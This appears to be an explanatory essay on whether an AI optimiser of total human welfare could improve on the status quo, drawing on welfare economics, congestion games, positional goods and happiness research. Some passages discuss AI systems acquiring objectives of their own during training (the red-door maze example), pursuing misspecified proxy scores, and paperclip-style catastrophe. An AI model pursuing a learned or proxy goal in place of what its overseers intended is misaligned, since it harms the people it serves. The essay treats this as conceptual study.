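# Can a system that maximises total human welfare do better than the status quo?

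## What would count as doing better than the status quo?

Utilitarianism is the family of moral theories on which the right choice is the one that maximises total well-being. Philosophers and economists have argued since the eighteenth century over whether people and governments should follow it, and the debate now includes machines. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes, as a theoretical benchmark, an AI system that scores every available choice for social welfare and adopts the one with the highest score. One of the scores the paper discusses is the plain sum of everybody's well-being. Sceptics doubt that a system with that aim could do more than preserve the world as it is. They argue that one person's gain is another's loss, that nobody can add up the welfare of different people, or that any target people wrote down would be wrong. Others answer that present conditions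 fall far short of what people could have. Both "better" and "status quo" have more than one meaning in this dispute, so the definitions come first.

### The optimiser and its options

An optimiser is a system that searches its options and takes the one that scores highest on a given objective. This definition follows *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which also requires the system to contain an explicit representation of the objective. The paper's example of something that is not an optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but compares no alternatives, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a vaccine can raise welfare without being an optimiser. A program that predicts the results of several plans and carries out the most promising one is an optimiser.

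The feasible set, F, contains every outcome that the optimiser could bring about. An outcome is a whole course of events, including its consequences for everyone, rather than a single action. F depends on the state of technology and on the system's powers, so a program that only gives advice has a smaller feasible set than one that runs a water company. It also matters whom the system works for. John Hicks observed in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939) that society as a whole is limited only by its resources and what it can make from them. An individual is also limited by other people's wants.

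### Welfare and its sum

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value. For example, giving to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Welfare also differs from wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out. Welfare can fall below zero, as in a life of unending agony that is worse for the person than no life at all.

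Most philosophers sort accounts of welfare into three families, a scheme that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists came to favour this view because choices can reveal preferences, while pleasures are hard to measure. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

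The choice among these accounts can change what an optimiser would do. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experience they value, such as writing a great novel, while hiding the fact that none of it is happening. If pleasure is all that counts, connecting everyone to reliable machines could be an enormous gain. On a desire theory, a user who wanted to write a novel doesn't get what she wanted, because the machine gives her only the experience of writing one.

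Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, objects that the threefold scheme leaves out the view that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, as long as the satisfaction does not rest on basic errors about that life. He also distinguishes additive theories, on which the value of a life is the sum of the goods and bads in it, from theories on which their order matters too. On theories of the second kind, a life that rises from failure to success goes better than one with the same events in reverse. The argument below does not depend on which of these views is correct, but it does require the correct view to yield a number for each person.

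Suppose that it does, and write wᵢ(x) for the welfare of person i in outcome x. Aggregate welfare is the sum over the n people who count:

W(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)

W, the sum of individual welfare levels, is one example of a social welfare function, which is any rule that turns those levels into a single ranking or score for society. Another, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. If two people could have levels of 9 and 1, or of 4 and 4, the first outcome has the higher sum (10 against 8), but the Rawlsian rule ranks the second higher because its worst-off person has 4 instead of 1. An optimiser that maximises the sum gives no weight to equality for its own sake.

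### Two meanings of "status quo"

"Status quo" can mean the present state, which is the world as it is today, imagined as staying the same. It can also mean the default path, which is what would happen from now on if the optimiser did nothing. The two can be very different.

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, draw water from a well that is slowly silting up, and we measure each person's welfare over the next twenty years. If today's supply lasted the whole period, each would have a welfare of 6, and total welfare, W, would be 12. If nobody intervenes, the supply dwindles and each has a welfare of 5, so W is 10. An optimiser that does nothing therefore achieves a W of 10. To achieve 12, it would have to keep the well clear year after year, which is a substantial intervention that it may not be able to carry out.

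The claim that an optimiser could "only preserve the status quo" could mean either that it doesn't intervene or that it actively prevents change. An optimiser can nearly always choose not to intervene, but it usually can't keep the world as it is, because people age and go on making plans, and equipment wears out.

The default path may also be better than the present state, as when medicine and incomes are improving without any help from the system. Suppose W is 12 today and would average 15 on the default path. A system that brought about 13 would improve on today but leave W 2 units lower than it would have been without the system. The default path is therefore the more informative baseline for judging what an optimiser contributes, though the present state is closer to what people have in mind when they ask whether life will get better.

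### Improvements with losers and without

A change can raise W and still hurt someone, because a large gain to one person can outweigh a smaller loss to another. Economists have therefore looked for a notion of improvement that avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss. A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Any such change raises W, because at least one term in the sum goes up and none goes down.

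The Pareto improvement is a very demanding practical standard. Hicks noted that ordinary changes in economic policy alter prices, and that any price change helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, concludes from this that almost no change affecting many people is a Pareto improvement, so almost every outcome counts as efficient. An optimiser that could act only when nobody lost would leave most things as they were, even if changing them would bring very large gains.

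In the late 1930s economists tried to loosen the standard without going back to adding up people's welfare. Their usual example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports. Repeal helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued that the community's gain exceeded the landowners' loss only if everyone affected was treated as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied that this comparison was unnecessary because it was enough that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. John Hicks adopted the same criterion, now called the Kaldor-Hicks or compensation test.

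A change passes the test if the winners could compensate the losers, but it becomes a Pareto improvement only if someone actually pays the compensation. Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should be compensated was a political question. Hicks admitted that reformers had usually not paid, and that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims".

The test also differs from a comparison of W because it measures gains and losses in money or goods. If a rich man would pay up to 1,000 pounds for a change, and a poor man would accept it in return for 800, the change passes. But if it adds one unit to the rich man's welfare and takes four from the poor man's, and no money changes hands, W falls by three.

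The Kaldor-Hicks test also has a logical problem, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change increases the total supply of one good and reduces that of another, the winners may be able to compensate the losers, but the winners from reversing the change may be able to do the same. The test then ranks each situation above the other, as *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains. Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. An optimiser that maximises W does not have this problem, since two numbers cannot each be larger than the other, but it needs the comparisons between people's welfare that Kaldor and Hicks were trying to avoid.

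### The argument from the option of doing nothing

The simplest case for expecting improvement uses very little of this. Let d be the default path. The optimiser can always do nothing, so d belongs to F. Let x* be the outcome in F with the highest W. Since x* scores at least as high as everything else in F, it scores at least as high as d:

W(x*) ≥ W(d)

The two sides are equal only if the default path, d, already has the highest W in F. Otherwise, the optimiser does strictly better than it would by not intervening. If F is infinite, there may be no best outcome, because each outcome could have a slightly better one. Even then, some outcome in F has a higher W than d.

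Ana and Ben's well illustrates the argument's conclusion. The optimiser can do nothing, patch the pipe that leads to Ana's house, or drill a deep well on Ana's land that draws down Ben's supply.

| Course of events | Ana | Ben | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state held constant (not available) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Do nothing (default path) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Patch Ana's pipe | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Drill the deep well | 10 | 3 | 13 |

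The optimiser drills, which raises total welfare (W) from 10 to 13 but lowers Ben's from 5 to 3. Patching the pipe would have been a Pareto improvement on the default path, but the optimiser rejects it because W would be only 11. If drilling were impossible, it would patch the pipe, which beats the default path but still leaves the neighbours worse off than they are now. If it could do neither, it would do nothing, but only because it had no better option.

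Compensation is one more option the optimiser can choose. Suppose Ana would pay up to 900 pounds for the deep well and Ben would accept it for 600, so the project passes the compensation test. If a payment of 750 would bring Ana down to 7 and Ben up to 5.5, both would be better off than on the default path. But W would be 12.5, which is lower than without the payment, so an optimiser of the plain sum would drill without paying. It would make the payment if the money were worth more to Ben than to Ana. The argument therefore shows that the total will be no lower than on the default path. It does not show that any particular person will do at least as well, or how large the gain in the total will be.

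### What the argument assumes

The inequality follows from the meaning of "highest", so an objection can only challenge the four conditions under which it applies to a real system.

W has to be well defined. Each person's welfare must be a number on a scale that everyone shares, and it must be settled who counts. Hicks compared the task to taking a temperature with a great many thermometers that work on different principles, and he regarded equal weights as just one possible system. The choice of weights can change the ranking. If one unit on Ben's scale equals three on Ana's, the totals become 20 for doing nothing, 21 for the pipe and 19 for the deep well, which makes drilling the worst option. Only the pipe beats doing nothing under every set of positive weights. Sceptics who say that welfare cannot be compared between people deny this first condition, as do those who say that the sum has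 no fixed meaning once the optimiser's choices affect who will exist.

The optimiser's score also has to equal W. If it uses a different score S, we can conclude only that S(x*) ≥ S(d). A system that scored plans by litres of water pumped might run the pumps until the well collapsed. Korinek and Balwit list three stages at which a goal can go wrong. People may misjudge what they want, fail to convey it, or get a system that translates it into the wrong actions. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system shaped by training may acquire an objective of its own. In their example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may instead learn to seek red things, and nobody can tell which it has learned until it meets a blue door. Those who argue that any target we could write down would be wrong deny that the score would equal W. Those who expect a system loyal to existing human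 values to freeze the world also deny this, but for a different reason, since such a system would be scoring closeness to what people value now.

The third condition is that the optimiser can find better options and carry them out. Any outcome above d will do, but the optimiser has to recognise it beforehand. Hicks distinguished a planned optimum from a realised one. Producers act on the costs and prices they expect, and if those expectations are wrong, the result is not the optimum they planned. An optimiser that acts on forecasts faces the same risk. Some sceptics deny that this condition holds, because they think the necessary knowledge is too scattered or too private for any central system to gather.

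Finally, the mere presence of the optimiser must change nothing. The default path is what happens when the system exists but stays idle, which may differ from what happens if nobody builds it. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a closed physical system containing both the optimiser and what it optimises. On that view, a machine cannot sit idle without affecting the rest of the system. Suppose Ana and Ben stop clearing silt because they expect the machine to do it. The idle path then falls from 10 to 8. If the machine's best plan reaches 9, it has improved on idling, but the neighbours are still worse off than if they had never had it. Critics who think that people would come to depend on such a system, or that building it would use up more than it returned, are denying that this condition holds.

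A sceptic could accept all four conditions and still expect no improvement if they think the default path already maximises W. This would be true if every gain to one person were an equal loss to someone else, because all the outcomes in F would then have the same total. It would also be true if people's happiness always returned to a fixed level whatever happened to them, at least if the optimiser measured welfare by happiness and could not change how many people there were or how long they lived.

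## Is one person's gain always another person's loss?

A situation is zero-sum when gains and losses always cancel out. Poker between friends is zero-sum in money because the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. The sceptic claims that human life as a whole is zero-sum too.

### The case for a zero-sum world

The claim that one person's gain is always another's loss starts from the fact that people want things they cannot all have. Two siblings want the same bedroom. Governments want influence over the same territory, and political parties want different laws for the same country. Even one person can want both to attend a friend's party and to spend that evening at home with family. On this view, a tool only helps decide who gets their way, and a more powerful tool does the same in bigger disputes. A very capable system would then give some people what they want and leave everyone else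 worse off.

The case that one person's gain is another's loss is stronger when people care about rank. If every yacht owner in a harbour wants the longest yacht, lengthening all the yachts equally would make none of them more satisfied. Moral goals conflict as well. Someone who wants to maximise happiness might accept the endless torture of one victim in return for bliss for everyone else, while someone who wants to minimise suffering might refuse. No outcome satisfies both, so an optimiser that tried to serve everybody could apparently only move satisfaction from one person to another.

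These examples show that people's aims conflict, but they don't show that W is constant. War is evidence that it isn't, because both sides lose soldiers and the fighting ruins cities that neither side can then use. If a war lies on the default path, an optimiser that could prevent it would usually raise W. The sceptic therefore has to argue instead that the default path already has the highest W available, even though many outcomes are worse. One feasible outcome with a higher total is enough to refute that.

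### Resources, welfare and values

Much of the zero-sum claim's appeal comes from treating three kinds of conflict as one. In a conflict over resources, people divide a fixed stock, so more for one leaves less for another. In a conflict over welfare, improving one person's life makes another's worse. In a conflict over values, people disagree about what the world should be like. Two people with plenty to eat can still have a conflict over values, such as whether to ban meat.

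The total can change even when two people's interests are opposed. If Ana and Ben divide ten litres of water and each wants more, every change to the division hurts one of them. But if a litre does Ben more good than it does Ana, moving it to him raises W. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of technology, similarly points out in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that when two parties divide fixed resources, one can lose more utility than the other gains, even though their interests are directly opposed.

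### Why fixed resources do not fix welfare

Suppose that a person's welfare equals the natural logarithm of their income. On this assumption every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, about 0.693, whether it takes someone from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000. Now move 1,000 from a person with 100,000 to a person with 1,000:

Richer person: ln(99,000) − ln(100,000) ≈ −0.010

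Poorer person: ln(2,000) − ln(1,000) ≈ +0.693

The two people have 101,000 between them before and after the transfer, but W has risen by about 0.683.

Total welfare can rise even if most of the transfer is lost. If 90% is lost, the poorer person receives only 100, which adds ln(1,100) − ln(1,000), or about 0.095, to their welfare. W still rises by about 0.085, although the two people together have 900 less. W rises as long as the poorer person receives more than about 10 of the original 1,000.

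The result depends on the gap between the two incomes. If the second person started with 95,000 instead of 1,000, the same transfer would raise W by only about 0.0004, and losing 5% of the money on the way would turn that gain into a small loss. The result also depends on how the benefit of an extra pound changes with income. If an extra pound did everybody the same amount of good however rich they were, a transfer without waste would leave W unchanged, and any waste would lower it. The zero-sum claim about money becomes a zero-sum claim about welfare only on that assumption. Few economists would accept it, because a person with very little money usually spends the next pound on something more urgent than a richer person would.

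The example assumes that both people's welfare follows the same curve on a shared scale. It also describes a single unexpected transfer, whereas people who expect the state to take their income every year may decide to earn less. The richer person still loses, so the transfer is not a Pareto improvement.

Trade can make people better off without making anyone worse off, even when the stock of goods is fixed. If Ana owns two ladders, Ben owns two wheelbarrows, and each needs one of each, swapping a ladder for a wheelbarrow leaves both better off. An optimiser could raise W by finding swaps like this that people have missed.

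### Welfare that uncoordinated choices waste

People can also make themselves worse off when each chooses sensibly. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed an example with two roads in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and later writers have simplified it. In the simplified version, many drivers travel from one town to another every morning by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do.

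A driver who wants to arrive as early as possible takes the narrow road, because it never takes longer than the wide one. Every driver reasons in this way, so x is 1 and everybody spends an hour on the road. A planner who sent a share x along the narrow road and the rest along the wide one would produce an average travel time of

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

The average journey time is lowest when x is 1/2, at 3/4 of an hour. Drivers on the narrow road now take half an hour, and those on the wide road take one hour, as before. Half the drivers get a shorter journey and nobody gets a longer one, so the plan is a Pareto improvement if a shorter journey makes a driver better off and nothing else changes.

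The drivers cannot easily reach this result on their own. Anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching, and if enough of them did, the gain would disappear. A planner could have the two halves swap roads every day, so that each driver averages 45 minutes, or charge a toll on the narrow road that drivers regard as equal to half an hour of their time. With the toll, a driver on the narrow road would spend half an hour travelling and pay the equivalent of another half hour, which would leave them no better off than a driver who spends an hour on the wide road. The whole benefit would be the toll revenue, and the drivers would gain only if somebody spent that money on them or gave it back.

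Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos, in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), worked out how large this kind of waste can be. They divided the average travel time when drivers choose their own routes by the lowest possible average, a ratio computer scientists call the price of anarchy. In Pigou's example it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. They proved that it can never exceed 4/3 in any road network where the travel time on each road is a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Perfect coordination in such a network can therefore save at most a quarter of the time that drivers now spend.

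The limit disappears when congestion sets in more suddenly. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full. Without coordination, everyone still ends up on it and takes an hour. A planner who kept about 21% of drivers off it would cut the average to roughly 17 minutes. With still higher powers, the best average falls towards zero while the uncoordinated average stays at one hour. How much an optimiser could save therefore depends on how the particular system responds to crowding.

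An arms race wastes welfare even though the contest for advantage is zero-sum. In a simple example, the populations of two countries each start with a total welfare of 10. Arming lowers a country's welfare by 2. A country that arms alone also gains an advantage that adds 5 to its welfare and takes 5 from its rival's. If both arm, neither has an advantage.

| Choice | Country A | Country B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
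| Neither arms | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only A arms | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Both arm | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Country A does better by arming whatever B does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if B does not arm, and 8 instead of 5 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both arm and both end up with 8. The advantage is zero-sum, but the weapons use up resources that could have gone to something else. An optimiser that could arrange and verify disarmament would raise W from 16 to 20, and both countries would gain. If neither country trusted the verification, that outcome would not be feasible, even if many people in both countries wanted it.

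### Goods that many people can use at once

Food is a rival good, because once one person has eaten a loaf nobody else can. Knowledge is mostly non-rival. When one doctor learns that a mixture of sugar, salt and clean water can save a child with severe diarrhoea, every other doctor can still use it. If a discovery adds 0.01 to the welfare of each of a billion people, W rises by ten million without anyone giving anything up, apart from the resources needed to make and spread the discovery. Some information is an exception, such as a tip about tomorrow's share prices, which is valuable mainly because other traders don't have it.

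Drexler lists non-rival goods among the reasons why conflict over resources might weaken as technology improves, but the main argument of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* is about growth. Drexler argues that if two parties with logarithmic utility are dividing a fixed stock and learn that it could become 1,000 times larger, each would care much more about securing a share of the expansion than about getting 90% of the total instead of 50%.

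The table shows how far this works when each side starts with half of a stock of 1. It gives the change in each side's welfare, measured as the logarithm of what it holds, for three sizes of the future stock. In the last column, a side that tries to seize 90% and fails goes back to its original 0.5 and gets none of the growth.

| Future stock | Each side, if they split it equally | A side that takes 90% | The side left with 10% | Chance of success above which seizing pays |
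|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 | 0% |
| 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 | 41% |
| 1,000 | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 | 92% |

With a 50% expansion, a side that expects to win a fight more than 41% of the time does better by fighting. With a 1,000-fold expansion, it needs to be at least 92% sure of winning. Even the side left with 10% ends up 200 times richer than it began after a 1,000-fold expansion, but much poorer after a 50% expansion. If losing a fight could mean death or ruin, as in a nuclear war, the required odds are higher still.

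But taking 90% instead of half adds the same 0.59 in every row, so the temptation does not shrink on this scale. A side risks more by giving in to it as the total grows, but a side that could seize the larger share safely would still want to. Drexler answers that the logarithm leaves something out, since most people would try much harder to double an income of 100,000 than to double a windfall of 100 million. His answer requires both sides to foresee the whole expansion and treat it as a single decision. If growth arrived in small steps, each step would look more like the middle row.

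*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* also concedes that the desire for power over other people remains a problem. A dictator might refuse to open his country's borders even if doing so would make him richer, because he would lose control of his subjects. If opening the borders made 20 million people better off and one man worse off, W would almost certainly rise. But the change would not be a Pareto improvement, and the people who would lose from a change are sometimes the ones with the power to block it.

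### People who want others to lose

Everything so far assumes that people mainly care about how their own lives go. Hostility makes things harder. Let u be how well a person's life goes if we leave the other person out of it, and let s be the strength of each person's hostility:

Ana's welfare = u(Ana) − s · u(Ben)

Ben's welfare = u(Ben) − s · u(Ana)

W = (1 − s) · (u(Ana) + u(Ben))

If s is 0, the two people are indifferent to each other and improvements in their lives count in full. If s is 1/2, half of every improvement is lost to the other's resentment, but W still rises. If s is 1, W is zero whatever happens, and the sceptic is right. If s is greater than 1, an optimiser would raise W by making both lives worse. The formula also holds for a large population if each person resents the average life of all the others.

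The world would therefore be zero-sum only if hostility, averaged across everyone who counts, had one precise value. Parents usually have a negative s towards their children, since they are glad when the children do well, and a gain to the child then counts in W more than once. Most people seem close to indifferent towards most strangers. A person who values a good only for the rank it confers does fit the case where s is 1, at least for that good. How much of human happiness depends on rank is an empirical question.

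The answer also depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, a sadist's enjoyment counts, but an optimiser could look for a source of the same enjoyment that does less harm. If welfare is getting what one wants, even a convincing imitation wouldn't satisfy the sadist's preference, because the sadist wants real victims. The economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving antisocial preferences, such as sadism and malice, out of the sum. That removes the problem by stipulation, and someone still has to draw the line between malice and, say, a victim's wish to see a criminal punished.

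### Values that agree now and might not later

A more difficult version of the sceptic's case concerns values. On this view, people get along tolerably well today because nobody has enough power to get everything they want. AI Impacts makes this case in *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). The argument is that people who agree about what would be good in the present world may want very different outcomes once they have much more power. Advanced AI may give some people that power, and the results may then be catastrophic by the standards of most others.

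In one example, a utilitarian and a Christian both work to reduce poverty. With far greater control over the world, the utilitarian might replace human beings with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. AI Impacts quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who explains that such people agree at present because every moral system has to fit the same familiar cases, in which stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. Ordinary life therefore seldom reveals where the systems differ.

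Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) argues that this is a problem for people who fear AI but trust human beings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped by goals even slightly different from human ones would contain almost nothing of value. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into them. One of Yudkowsky's milder examples is a future without boredom, in which minds replay a single perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be happy with roughly that future. If small differences in values are disastrous when someone has enormous power, then his friends, given that power, would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky as the paperclip machine.

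Carlsmith points out that the reasoning applies to people as well as machines, so by the same logic each person should regard everyone else's values as a threat. Values also change when someone reads a book or falls in love, so a person should distrust even their own future self. The only safe ruler would be one's present self. Carlsmith does not hold this view. He thinks several of the premises are questionable and that a great many people, given such power, would produce a far better world than the paperclip machine would. He also describes the assumption that people would agree after enough reflection as convenient and so far undefended.

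Readers of the essay argued about whether the worry applies outside extreme cases. One pointed out that every birth adds someone whose values differ from one's own. If that were bad for the people already alive, each of them should prefer a world of 800 million to a world of 8 billion, because their share of power would be larger. Yet larger populations have brought more trade and invention, and most people are probably better off for it. Another reader objected that this works only because people share important concerns and mostly care about one another, and that adding only ruthless cheats wouldn't bring the same benefits. This is a good objection, but the reader who made it still accepts that ordinary differences in values haven't made ordinary life zero-sum.

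Political opponents who deny sharing any basic goals can still have a common interest. Alexander's *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* quotes the blogger Ozy, who describes conservatives as people with different aims who are willing to sacrifice things that really matter. Ozy still sees room for compromise, because open war would be unpleasant for everyone. If both sides prefer peace to war, one side's gain from peace is not the other's loss, whatever else they disagree about.

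### Serving people without sharing their values

Another reply to Carlsmith suggests that an optimiser may not need to settle these disagreements. Suppose every person wants plenty of tasty food and doesn't care whether anyone else starves. Their goals have nothing in common, since each would happily take everything, but they can all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone. The machine has to take account of what people want, but it doesn't have to want the same things itself, just as a doctor can treat patients of rival religions without adopting any of those religions.

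Suppose Ana wants a chapel on the only building plot in the village and Ben wants a theatre. Whoever wins gains 3 units of welfare and whoever loses gives up 3, so the dispute is zero-sum. Apart from the dispute, each has a welfare of 5. If the chapel wins on the default path, Ana has 8 and Ben has 2, so total welfare, W, is 10. If an optimiser also clears their well and treats their illnesses, each gains 3, so Ana has 11, Ben has 5, and W is 16. They still disagree about the plot, but even Ben is better off than on the default path. The optimiser has no reason to take a side, since W would also be 16 with the theatre.

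*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives a reason to expect many real conflicts to be like this one. People's non-moral preferences tend to be about their own lives rather than how all the matter in the universe is arranged, and the universe is large. Where preferences extend further, groups may be able to negotiate.

The reply fails when there is no limit to what someone wants from the shared world. If Ana wanted as many chapels as possible, every field that grew Ben's food would be a loss to her. The researcher Katja Grace, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but when energy runs short, each needs it for their own project. Their different values then lead to a conflict over resources, which no amount of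 growth can settle because both projects can use any amount of resources.

Whether such wishes belong in W depends on the theory of welfare. If only pleasure matters, a chapel on the far side of the galaxy does Ana no good unless she believes it is there. If satisfying any of her desires makes her life better, the chapel benefits her even if she never learns of it, and her wish competes with everyone else's. A theory that counts only desires about one's own life would exclude most of these wishes.

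Another reply to Carlsmith is that one person's values can include a concern for what others want. If Ana wants Ben to get what he wants, giving her more power need not drive their goals apart, because her goals are tied to his. The reader who proposed this was unsure whether a person's values would keep that tie after long reflection, but thought it plausible for the right person. An optimiser of W has such a tie by definition, since each person's welfare is a term in its objective. The dangerous rulers in AI Impacts' example lack this tie because they maximise a vision of their own instead of W. Their failure shows that giving an optimiser the wrong objective is dangerous, not that raising the total is impossible.

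But people also disagree about whether to maximise W. The Christian in the example could agree that an optimiser had raised total welfare and still think it had made the world worse. So could someone who cares more about rights or equality. The optimiser serves such people only in the sense that it makes their lives go better.

People who expect to lose the argument about values may also fight over who controls the system. In his next essay, Carlsmith describes the underlying worry as a refusal to trust anyone, human or machine, to reshape the universe according to their own considered values. People can live with that mistrust today because institutions and rival powers keep any one person from gaining total control. A machine powerful enough to remove those checks would give each faction a reason to seize it first or to destroy it. The harm from that struggle would reduce any gain in W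 the machine could produce, even if the machine treated everybody's welfare equally.

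## Can total happiness be raised at all?

Total happiness might stay the same even if everyone's circumstances improved, for two reasons. People compare themselves with others, so a gain that everybody shares may leave them feeling much as they did before. They also get used to change, whether good or bad. If either tendency were strong enough, an optimiser could double every income in the world and hardly anybody would be happier a few years later.

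### Goods that depend on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for a good whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others do. A university degree, for example, helps people get sought-after jobs partly because other applicants don't have one. If every applicant earns a degree, nobody gains an advantage from it, employers can ask for a second, and the number of good jobs stays the same.

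In the purest case, rank is all that matters. Suppose n people stand in a single ranking with no ties, and whoever holds position r gets v(r) units of welfare from it. Exactly one person holds each position, so the welfare that people draw from rank always adds up to

v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)

Suppose three people are ranked, and first, second and third place are worth 5, 2 and 0 to whoever holds them. The total is 7 whoever comes first. If Ana moves from last place to first, she gains 5, while the two people she overtakes lose 3 and 2. An optimiser therefore can't raise the total by changing the ranking.

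This result holds only if everyone values rank alike. Suppose Ana gets 6 units of happiness from coming first and none from coming second, while Ben gets 3 from coming first and 2 from coming second. Total happiness is then 8 if Ana wins and 3 if Ben does.

It also requires a single ranking. If Ana cares only about chess and Ben only about football, each can come first in their own contest. If first place is worth 5 and second place nothing, their total is 10, whereas one shared contest would give them 5. Splitting a large contest into smaller ones might help too, since ten local music competitions have ten winners and a national one has a single winner. But if musicians care about the proportion of rivals they beat, splitting the contest doesn't help, because on average they beat half their rivals either way.

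Most goods also benefit their owner in ways that have nothing to do with rank. An anaesthetic stops the pain of surgery however many other patients receive one. If each person's welfare is the value of what they consume, g(c), plus the value of their rank, then

W = g(c₁) + g(c₂) + … + g(cₙ) + a constant

Any improvement in what people consume now raises W in full. The optimiser could also save the effort people spend competing for rank. If Ana and Ben each work extra hours to get ahead of the other and finish in the same order as before, they have wasted that effort, like the two countries that both armed. The economist Robert Frank also compares this kind of competition to an arms race, and has argued for a steeply progressive consumption tax for that reason.

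Some goods are more positional than others. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary societies with the same prices. In one, they would earn 50,000 dollars a year and everyone else 25,000. In the other, they would earn 100,000 and everyone else 200,000. About half preferred the first society, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead of others. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holiday time. If these answers reflect how people would feel, an optimiser could raise W by shifting effort from income towards free time, because comparison would cancel less of the benefit. But the choices were hypothetical, and students and staff at a school of public health are not representative of people in general.

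### Income relative to the average

A ranking ignores the size of the gaps between people's incomes. To include them, suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their income to the mean income. The table shows how welfare changes for two people with incomes of 1 and 3 when both incomes double, and when the two share the original total equally.

| Incomes | Mean | Poorer person's welfare | Richer person's welfare | W |
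|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −0.69 | +0.41 | −0.29 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | −0.69 | +0.41 | −0.29 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling both incomes doesn't change W, but equalising them raises it from about −0.29 to 0. So even if people cared only about relative income, the total could still rise. On this assumption, however, W can't rise above 0, so once incomes were equal an optimiser would gain nothing more by changing them. It also wouldn't matter if equalising incomes left everyone with half as much to spend, which suggests that the assumption is too extreme.

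A more realistic formula lets both absolute and relative income count:

Welfare = ln(own income) − k · ln(mean income)

If k is 0, people ignore what others earn, and if k is 1, only relative income matters, as in the table. Doubling every income adds (1 − k) · 0.69 to each person's welfare, which is 0.14 if k is 0.8. Economic growth therefore raises total welfare if k is less than 1.

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) found something close to that worst case. Luttmer matched survey answers from about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, to average earnings in the areas where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about as large a drop in reported happiness as a similar fall in a person's own income. The association was stronger among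 people who socialised more with their neighbours, as one would expect if comparison were the cause.

*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) complicates this earlier result. In its Gallup survey data, higher median incomes in a person's ZIP code went with greater well-being, but higher median incomes across the metropolitan area went with less. The paper also lists ways other people's money can affect someone who feels no envy. Rich neighbours help pay for public goods, but they can also raise the cost of living. If rents explain part of the regional effect, building more homes would reduce the harm, even if people kept comparing themselves with others.

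Both studies are also about income. People may resent a neighbour's pay rise but still be glad when the neighbour recovers from an illness. An optimiser that found k close to 1 for money would have reason to work on health, safety or loneliness instead.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

Adaptation is the return of reported happiness towards its earlier level after circumstances change. The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also reported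 less pleasure than the comparison group from ordinary activities such as talking to a friend.

The accident victims' average was 2.96, well below the comparison group's, though popular accounts often say they were as happy as everyone else. The study also could not show that winning has no effect. If the typical spread of answers within each group was about one point, comparing 22 people with another 22 could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 or more. The researchers met each person only once, so they had no record of how happy anyone had been before the win or the accident.

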